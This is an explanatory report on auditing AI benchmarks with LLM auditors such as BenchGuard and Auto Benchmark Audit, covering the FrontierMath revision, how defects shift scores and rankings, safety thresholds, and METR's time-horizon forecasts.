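The two columns of match rates resemble precision, the share of findings that are correct. They may understate it because the experts' list may be incomplete. In one BIXBench task, the reference solution drops two samples that the instructions never mention. All five models flagged this, but the finding counted as unmatched because the experts had not. The match rates may also overstate precision because they cover only the 17 tasks that the experts had revised, where a finding is most likely to be right.

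The five models reported 383 findings on all 50 tasks, and 272 of them matched nothing on the experts' list. Tu and colleagues sorted these by hand:

- 112 were general complaints about scoring, with no demonstrated harm.
- 48 disputed scientific choices that were defensible.
- 44 asked for information that the environment already supplied.
- 44 were reasonable clarifications that would not affect a score.
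- 24 described contradictions that could change an answer. After the removal of duplicates, they concerned five tasks, including one where the scoring code deletes a minus sign.

Of the findings, 29% at least partly matched an issue the experts had identified, and another 6% pointed to a possible new defect. The rest were of little use. But the models finished the whole audit in less than 12 minutes, and the team sorted the unmatched findings in less than an hour. False alarms would take longer to sort on long coding tasks, where checking a single claim can mean running the project.

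Showing the auditor an agent's attempt does not always help. On ScienceAgentBench, when the models were shown the agent's program, Opus 4.6 found 11 defects instead of 10, and the five models together found all 12. On BIXBench, where the models saw only short summaries of attempts, Gemini 3.0 Flash went from 11 exact matches to 16, but Opus 4.6 fell from 13 to 8.

### Auto Benchmark Audit

Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, applied a similar idea to 168 benchmarks. Some had been cited by at least two of five AI developers in recent model releases, and the rest came from papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. The team audited 34,285 tasks in all, with at most a few hundred from most of the benchmarks.

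Auto Benchmark Audit uses two agents. A collector downloads the benchmark and writes a program that locates the parts of each task. An auditor (Claude Opus 4.7 in the main study) then opens the files and can search them and run commands. BenchGuard instead makes a single call to the model with the text already in the prompt. Auto Benchmark Audit's extra steps raise the price to about $0.60 per task, compared with $0.12 for BenchGuard with Opus 4.6. Auditing a 500-task benchmark with Auto Benchmark Audit costs $200 to $400.

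In static mode, the auditor reads only the task's definition. In trajectory mode, it also reads the record of an agent's attempt and the test output, which can expose faults such as a website that has stopped working. Across eight benchmarks, the share of tasks flagged for major issues was 8.5 percentage points higher in trajectory mode. On average, static mode caught only 53% of the major issues that trajectory mode found. Similarly, when Dan and colleagues repaired SWE-bench Pro, they flagged 161 tasks using an AI agent that only read the files, and another 39 using a model that read agents' failed attempts.

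For severity, the auditor imagines giving the instructions, and nothing else, to five experienced developers in the field:

- Level 0 (no issue) means that the instructions are sufficient and the tests are fair. A task that is clear but very hard belongs here.
- Level 1 (minor) means that a competent developer could work out what is missing with deliberate effort, though some would choose another reasonable reading that the tests reject.
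- Level 2 (major) means that no amount of expertise could supply what is missing, or that the tests check something different from the task.

In static mode, the auditor found a major issue in 25.7% of the tasks and only minor issues in another 15.1%.

| Field | Benchmarks | Tasks audited | Major issue | Minor issue only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 14 | 3,060 | 13.2% | 8.1% |
| Coding | 24 | 5,041 | 14.1% | 14.2% |
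| Retrieval and search | 8 | 2,210 | 17.1% | 21.1% |
| Agents and tool use | 23 | 3,337 | 20.6% | 20.3% |
| Images and text | 37 | 8,330 | 24.7% | 13.3% |
| Science | 15 | 3,233 | 25.7% | 16.8% |
| Professional work | 8 | 1,160 | 38.4% | 24.4% |
| Medicine | 17 | 4,014 | 41.5% | 13.3% |
| Safety and alignment | 22 | 3,900 | 42.2% | 15.7% |

About two-thirds of the issues in mathematics and science concerned the instructions, since numerical answers are easy to score correctly. In safety and retrieval, more than half of the issues concerned the scoring, which often relies on an LLM judge or a rubric.

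### Checking the auditor against people

The best test of Auto Benchmark Audit comes from Terminal-Bench 2, whose maintainers proposed repairs to 22 tasks without seeing the auditor's findings. Four of these repairs were routine maintenance, such as providing more memory. Wang and colleagues divided the other repairs into 21 issues and ran the auditor in trajectory mode with Opus 4.6.

Recall is the share of known issues that an auditor finds. Under strict matching, which requires the same root cause, the auditor found 14 of the 21 known issues, a recall of 66.7%. It reported 24 findings on these tasks, 14 of which matched, a precision of 58.3%. With partial matches included, recall was 81.0% and precision was 70.8%.

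One defect the auditor caught is that the tests require the folder with an agent's program to contain only source code. An agent that compiles its program and leaves the result there fails, although the instructions don't mention this rule. The auditor missed a more serious fault, which is that an agent can pass by copying the exposed website files.

The precision of 58.3% is probably an underestimate, because the maintainers did not fix every issue. The team reviewed 11 more findings on tasks the maintainers had left alone and judged eight of them correct. Together with the first 24, that makes 22 correct findings out of 35, or 63%. These samples are small, and with only 21 known issues, the 95% confidence interval for recall runs from about 45% to 83%.

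Wang and colleagues also compared Auto Benchmark Audit with BenchGuard, using Opus 4.6 for both. On BIXBench, Auto Benchmark Audit exactly matched 15 of the 24 expert issues and BenchGuard matched 13. On ScienceAgentBench, each found 10 of the 12, so these results give little reason to prefer either system. Auto Benchmark Audit had 8 unmatched findings on BIXBench and BenchGuard had 10, and each had 13 on ScienceAgentBench.

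People reviewed samples of findings from well-known benchmarks. They fully confirmed 73% of 56 major findings and 63% of 30 minor ones. They also confirmed 23 of 25 major findings (92%) from trajectory mode on SWE-bench Verified.

### How far to trust the defect rates

The rates in the table are one model's judgements, and nobody has checked most of them. If f is the share of tasks that an auditor flags, the true share of defective tasks is

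p = f × precision / recall

With f at 25.7%, a precision of 73% and a recall of 66.7%, p is about 28%, which is close to f because the false alarms and misses nearly cancel. This estimate is rough because the recall comes from one benchmark and from the other mode, and the precision and recall may not hold elsewhere.

Static mode can miss many defective tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, it flagged 57 of the 500 tasks (11.4%), only 21 of them as major, whereas OpenAI's engineers found material defects in 82 of the 138 tasks they read. On SWE-bench Pro, static mode flagged 31% of the tasks, close to the roughly 30% that OpenAI's agents and engineers had reported, though the two audits may not have flagged the same tasks.

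The high rates in medicine and safety need even more caution. None of the 12 benchmarks in the manual review of static findings came from either field. The flags are also very unevenly spread across benchmarks. The auditor found major issues in 197 of 200 tasks from BenchmarkCards and 115 of 116 from PrefCleanBench, both safety benchmarks, and in 195 of 200 from ClinBench, a medical benchmark. A rate close to 100% suggests that a single fault affects every task. That fault may be in the benchmark's scoring or in the program that the collector wrote to find the files. Leaving out the four safety benchmarks where the auditor flagged at least 88% of the tasks would lower the safety rate from 42% to about a third.

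The 25.7% figure also depends on the choice of benchmarks, because one with more than a million tasks and one with 201 each contributed 200. Wang and colleagues left out creative writing and other work that only human opinion can grade, because the auditor needs a verifiable answer to compare with the instructions. Their rates therefore don't cover how often such tests are defective.

### Scores without the flagged tasks

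Wang and colleagues recalculated public leaderboards without all the tasks that trajectory mode had flagged. The average score rose by 9.9 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, 9.6 on Terminal-Bench 2 and 12.8 on DABstep, a test of data analysis. On SWE-bench Verified, the leading system's score rose from 79.2% to 90.8%, or to 84.1% when the team removed only the tasks with major issues.

Removing sound tasks that systems had failed just as often would have raised the scores by the same amount, so such a rise does not show that the removed tasks were defective. The team checked whether trajectory mode simply flags whatever agents fail, and found that it also flagged many tasks the agent had passed. But an auditor could still mistake some hard tasks for unfair ones. The 23 confirmed findings are better evidence of defects, and they support removing the tasks with major issues more than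 removing all the flagged tasks.

The top three systems on SWE-bench Verified kept their places. Further down, one system rose eight places and another fell eight. These moves mean little, because less than one percentage point separates fourth place from fifteenth on the new list.

Repairing tasks can affect scores less than removing them. ScienceAgentBench's makers later released a version that repaired defects BenchGuard had flagged. The five results that Tu and colleagues list for small open models changed by between −1.9 and +2.0 points after the repairs.

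### An auditor from the same family as the systems it affects

Auto Benchmark Audit uses a Claude model, and several systems on the recalculated leaderboards are built on Claude. This could bias the audit in favour of those systems, because models from one developer share much of their training and may interpret an ambiguous instruction the same way. When that interpretation causes Claude-based systems to fail a task, the auditor may flag the task as unfair because it finds the interpretation reasonable. It may also miss the ambiguity when the interpretation happens to match an unstated assumption in the reference solution.

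Suppose models A and B each solve 80 of 100 tasks. An auditor related to A wrongly flags five tasks that A failed and B solved. With those tasks removed, A scores 80/95 (84.2%) and B scores 75/95 (78.9%), so a tie becomes a lead of more than five points for A.

The published results show no bias of that size. Developers had tested the ForgeCode agent software on Terminal-Bench 2 with models from three companies. Removing every flagged task raised the score by 6.4 points with Claude Opus 4.6, 5.7 with GPT-5.4 and 7.5 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The Claude and GPT versions had been tied at 81.8%, and the Claude version led by 0.7 points after the removal. But one comparison on 89 tasks can't rule out a small bias.

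The choice of model affects which faults an auditor reports. In BenchGuard's audit of BIXBench, the two Claude models produced 30 of the 36 findings about unhandled randomness, and GPT-5.4 produced all seven about biased LLM judges. The choice of model can also affect how the auditors are scored. Gemini 3.0 Flash, which was both an auditor and the judge of what counted as a match, had the highest share of findings that matched at least partly. This may reflect better auditing or a bias toward its own way of describing faults.

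Using AI auditors from several developers reduces the risk, as long as evaluators don't discard a finding just because only one model made it. Evaluators can also decide which tasks to remove before seeing how each system scored on them. Developers who audit a benchmark on which their own models compete have a commercial reason to take both steps and to publish the list of removed tasks.

### Proving a finding by running it

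An AI auditor's model family matters less when the auditor has to prove its claims. In *Veritas* (2026), an AI auditor read the scoring programs for 82 tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of agent work, and wrote example solutions that it expected the programs to misjudge. The researchers first confirmed that the reference solution received full marks in their environment, then ran the examples through the actual scoring programs. In 27 of the 82 tasks (33%), the program accepted a wrong solution or rejected a correct one.

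The researchers also tested DeepSWE by removing one piece at a time from the reference patches. In 36 of 106 tasks, an incomplete patch still got full marks. Datacurve had reported that DeepSWE's tests accepted only 0.3% of agents' wrong patches, but agents may rarely make the omissions this method creates. Also, an incomplete patch that passes shows a flaw in the tests only if the instructions required the missing piece.

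*TestJack* (2026) applies the same principle to code that has already passed a benchmark's tests. Its auditor has to support each claim with concrete evidence, such as a script whose output contradicts the instructions. A second agent compares the auditor's new tests with the instructions and decides which to keep, since a new test can require something the instructions don't.

Running an example shows what the grader does, but someone still has to decide whether the example should have passed. If the instructions are ambiguous, two auditors can agree on the grader's output but disagree about whether it shows a defect. This method also cannot reveal a fault that the auditor never suspected, so models that overlook the same kinds of fault will still miss them.

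## How audits change scores, rankings and decisions

Once an auditor confirms a defect in a task, the benchmark's maintainers must decide what to do with the task and with every score that already includes it. Their choice determines whether readers can still compare new results with old ones.

### Repairing, removing or retiring

The options for correcting a score depend mostly on which part of the task was wrong. If the fault was only in the reference answer or the grader, the models answered the right question, and the maintainers can rescore the saved answers without rerunning the models. If the fault was in the instructions or the environment, the models attempted a different task, and someone has to run them again.

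Correcting an error in FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, can mean either rescoring saved answers or running models again. A model submits a short Python function that returns its answer. If a mathematician finds that the correct answer is 12, not 14, Epoch AI, the research group that runs the benchmark, can check the saved function against 12. But if the problem left out a condition, the saved function answers the flawed version, and the model needs to attempt the corrected one.

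| Action | What it requires | Effect on comparison with earlier results |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the answer or grader and rescore | Saved answers from every run | Old and new results stay comparable |
| Correct the instructions or environment and rerun | Access to the old models and money for new runs | Only models that are still available stay comparable |
| Remove the task | Each model's result on each task | Comparable after recalculation, but with a wider margin of error and perhaps a different mix of tasks |
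| Publish a new version | A version number on every score | Two series of scores, linked only by models with results on both |
| Retire the benchmark | A replacement | The series ends |

If scores aren't labeled with the benchmark version, a chart that shows older models' scores on the faulty version and newer models' scores on the repaired one will make the repair look like progress. Papers sometimes report different results for the same model on the same benchmark, and readers often can't tell whether the difference comes from the scaffold, the settings, the choice of tasks or the version of the grader. Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, rated how fully benchmark papers report such details, on a scale from 0 to 1. Eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, and four on older benchmarks with fixed questions averaged 0.66. One person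 did all the scoring in a single pass, so these figures are rough.

METR avoided the problem when it revised its time horizons in January 2026. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones (*METR Time Horizons*), and published the old and new estimates side by side (METR, 2026). Over the whole period, the doubling time for horizons hardly changed (195.8 days before the revision and 196.5 after). For the period since 2023, it fell from 165 days to 131, which raised estimated growth from 4.6 to about 6.9 times a year. Readers could see that these differences came from changes to the tasks, not the models. They could not tell how much came from removing flawed tasks, because METR added new ones at the same time.

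OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and later withdrew its support for SWE-bench Pro. This ended the company's own series of scores, but other developers can still quote the benchmarks, and another team repaired SWE-bench Pro three months after OpenAI withdrew its support. People who rely on scores therefore need a way to find out about audits, and Epoch AI launched Benchmark Reviews in October 2026 to provide one. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes it as an auditing initiative meant to provide consistent information on benchmark quality. It labels benchmarks as verified or flawed, or notes that there is too little information to judge.

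### The FrontierMath revision

Epoch AI has also had to audit its own benchmark, FrontierMath. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems, and a typical one takes a researcher in the field several hours to solve. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate problems to ones for advanced graduate students, and Tier 4 is research-level mathematics. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it.

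On May 11, 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed most of the flags were valid and promised new scores after a thorough human review. It released the revised benchmark on June 12. The changelog on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) gives the number of problems corrected and removed.

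| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems before the revision | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 | 135 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Share with errors | 43% | 38% | 42% |
| Problems after the revision | 295 | 43 | 338 |

The final share of 42% is higher than the third that Epoch mentioned in May, when the review was still under way, and it may include errors that were not fatal. Epoch repaired most of the faulty problems. It removed 7 of the 19 in Tier 4 but only 5 of the 128 in the easier tiers, perhaps because research-level problems are harder to fix.

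The revision changed some scores substantially. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, reportedly rose from 35% to 73% on Tier 4, while the order of the models stayed largely the same. The change in the number of problems helps explain the rise. Epoch normally reports scores on the private problems only. Tier 4 had 48 private problems before the revision, according to Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026). Two of the 43 remaining problems are public, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), which leaves 41 private ones. The two percentages match 17 solutions out of 48 and 30 out of 41.

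Removing problems can explain only a small part of the rise in GPT-5.5's score. If the model had failed all seven of the removed problems, removal alone would have raised its score from 17/48 to 17/41, or 41%. The rest of the rise came from 13 additional solutions. Epoch corrected only 12 problems in Tier 4, so if each score comes from a single run, at least one additional solution was to an unchanged problem. A model can easily solve a problem it previously failed when it gets a second attempt or when the evaluator changes the conditions of the run. A before-and-after comparison with a rerun therefore measures the effects of both the repairs and this variation.

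The revision also left less room for later models to improve. GPT-5.5 failed 31 private problems in the old Tier 4 but only 11 in the new one. An audit that improves a benchmark can therefore also lead to its earlier retirement.

Since then, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has taken the lead on mathematics benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*. Epoch has also introduced a much harder test, which Adamczewski and Bloom describe in *FrontierMath Erdős*. It consists of 68 problems that were still open in August 2026, chosen from a list of 652 associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and four other models solved none. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The test therefore has no answer key that could contain errors, but an auditor should still check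 that each Lean statement matches the conjecture.

### Audits that examine only failures

Correcting an answer key can lower a model's score as well as raise it, because the model's answer may have matched an error in the key. If auditors check only the answers marked wrong, their corrections can raise the score but not lower it.

Suppose a model passes 400 of 500 tasks, or 80%. Reviewers read its 100 failures and remove 60 tasks that they find to be broken, which raises the score to 400/440, or 90.9%. If they had also read the 400 passes, they might have found 40 in which the grader accepted bad work. The model would then have 360 real passes out of 440, or 81.8%. Auditing only the failures would suggest that the benchmark had understated the model's score by about 11 points, when the true figure was less than two.

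In general, if a model passes P of N tasks, and reviewers remove B broken tasks from its failures and find F false passes, the corrected score is

s = (P − F) / (N − B)

The false passes stay in the denominator because the model attempted those tasks and did them badly. If the reviewers had also removed those 40 tasks, the score would have been 360/400, or 90%, and the 40 bad solutions would not have counted against the model. Maintainers who find that a test is too weak should therefore strengthen it if they can, and keep the task.

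Reading all 400 passes takes a lot of work, so reviewers might draw random samples instead. If they read 50 failures and 50 passes from this model, they could expect to find about 30 broken tasks and 5 false passes, which scale up to the correct totals of 60 and 40. The estimate of false passes is less reliable, with a standard error of about 16 tasks compared with 5 for broken tasks, because each pass they read represents eight. An error of 16 tasks changes the final score by nearly four points. If reviewers can read only a limited number of tasks, they should read more passes than failures, even though defects are easier to find among failures.

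### What removal does to the margin of error

Every removal also leaves fewer tasks to measure with. If a model's score is s on n tasks, chosen as if at random from all the tasks of that kind, the standard error is

SE = √(s(1 − s) / n)

At a given score, removing 60 of 500 tasks raises the standard error by about 7%, which hardly matters. Removals matter more on small benchmarks. For a model that scores 50% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the standard error was 7.1 points with the original 50 problems and is 7.6 with the current 43. If Epoch had removed all 19 faulty problems instead of repairing 12 of them, it would be 9.0 points, and a difference of three problems between two models would equal nearly ten points. Across the whole benchmark, removing every faulty problem would have raised the standard error by 31%, whereas Epoch's removal of 12 problems raised it by less than 2%.

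The formula can also make a biased score look precise. In the example above, the standard error is 1.8 points for the original 80% and 1.4 for the inflated 90.9%, because scores near 100% vary less from one sample of tasks to another. Neither standard error includes the nine points of bias from reading only the failures.

### Whether defects matter if the order survives

FrontierMath had errors in 42% of its problems, but the ranking of the models barely changed. This could mean defects matter less than auditors think, at least for people who only want to know which model is better.

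The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, who published a book on benchmarks in 2026, has studied why they have helped the field despite their faults. He calls them "the mistake that made machine learning" and believes they are fundamentally broken but fixable, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). The article gives two examples of their influence. In 1987, the most advanced AI could not beat simple statistical methods on an American military benchmark for speech recognition, which contributed to a long decline in funding. In 2012, a neural network easily beat other programs at classifying ImageNet images, and researchers turned to deep learning.

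Both decisions depended on which method did better, not on its exact score. The wrong labels in ImageNet are too few to hide a large difference between two methods. If p₁ and p₂ are two systems' true scores, and a grader that treats both alike has a false fail rate of a and a false pass rate of b, the measured gap is

s₁ − s₂ = (p₁ − p₂)(1 − a − b)

As long as a and b add up to less than 1, the better system still comes out ahead.

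Rankings are less reliable when the gaps between systems are small or when a defect affects some systems more than others. For example, a system that is right 85% of the time will score 74.8% if the grader rejects 12% of its correct answers. A weaker system that is right 82% of the time will score 77.9% and rank higher if the grader rejects only 5% of its correct answers, perhaps because it happens to use the format the grader expects.

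When Auto Benchmark Audit recalculated the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, the large moves were among systems with nearly equal scores. This is compatible with the FrontierMath result, because errors mostly reorder systems that were already too close to separate. A company choosing a model can usually rely on a large score gap in a flawed benchmark, but it should ignore a small gap in any benchmark of this size, including a sound one.

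Some decisions depend on how good the best model is, and a correct ranking doesn't help with those. A research group that saw GPT-5.5 solve 35% of Tier 4 might have concluded that AI still failed on most research-level problems of this type. At 73%, it would have concluded that AI could solve most of them, even though the model's rank was about the same.

### Safety thresholds

Safety rules often apply when a model reaches a certain level of ability, regardless of how other models perform. If a developer had promised extra safeguards for any model that solved half of a test like Tier 4, GPT-5.5 would have been well below that threshold on its uncorrected score and well above it on its corrected score. OpenAI warns that flawed evaluations can misrepresent "safety cases", a developer's arguments that a model is safe enough to release, and can distort research priorities.

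A developer can allow for known faults by lowering the threshold. If a grader fails 20% of good work and passes 5% of bad work, a model that can do 50% of the tasks will score 42.5%, so a developer who wants to act when the true level reaches 50% should act at a measured 42.5%. This adjustment requires estimates of both error rates for models near the threshold, which is another reason to audit passes as well as failures. The developer should also act at a somewhat lower score than this to allow for the margin of error.

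### Forecasts and METR's time horizons

Forecasts of AI progress need both a level of ability and a rate of growth, and benchmark defects can affect the two differently. Many such forecasts now use METR's time horizons. *METR Time Horizons* treats growth of about tenfold a year as a sign that general AI might be three years away, as a median estimate.

METR updated its figures on November 20, 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's mostly software-related tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. According to the report's full title, these abilities "are getting harder to measure".

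The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested how much errors in the human times could change METR's time horizons. METR calculates how long a task takes people by averaging their successful attempts, and it uses estimates for tasks that nobody completed. Counting failed attempts as well raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Yet the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

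The doubling time is stable because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor leaves the rate of growth alone. If the horizon at time t is H₀ × 2^(t/D), where D is the doubling time, multiplying it by f changes the starting value H₀ but not D. It moves the date at which models reach any given horizon by

D × log₂ f

With D at 3.6 months and f at 2.3, the date moves by about 4.3 months. This error is small for a forecast of the next decade but serious for deciding whether today's model has crossed a threshold, because a reported 27 hours could mean anything from about 12 to 62 hours.

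Some errors can affect the growth rate. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and could change the doubling time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a different problem with comparing growth at different task lengths. Using results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks, Fithian estimated that difficulty for AI hardly rises as the time people need increases from 2 to 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside the 2-to-30-minute range, equal multiples of time correspond more closely to equal steps in difficulty.

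### Why the measurements are getting harder

Time horizons are most uncertain for the strongest models, because METR needs tasks that those models often fail, and by January 2026 it had relatively few that the latest models could not complete. That month, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Weeks later, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) concluded in March that the earlier forecasts seemed much too conservative, but did not take the 12-hour estimate literally. The November figure of up to 27 hours is close to the original prediction, though it comes from a different set of tasks.

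With so few long tasks, a handful of defects can change the result. If a model can do six of ten tasks that take people about 30 hours each, its horizon is above 30 hours. If faulty scoring rejects two of its six good solutions, it passes only four and its horizon appears to be below 30 hours. Writing more tasks would help, but having two people attempt each of 50 such tasks would take 3,000 hours of skilled work, and reviewers would still have to audit the tasks afterwards.

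METR has also added tasks that require judgement, where no program can check the result. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models rated philosophical arguments less well than people did. An auditor's best available check on such scores is to have other experts rate the same work without seeing the first ratings, because no hidden test or reference answer can settle them. If those experts disagree, METR cannot be sure how much of a model's low score reflects poor judgement.
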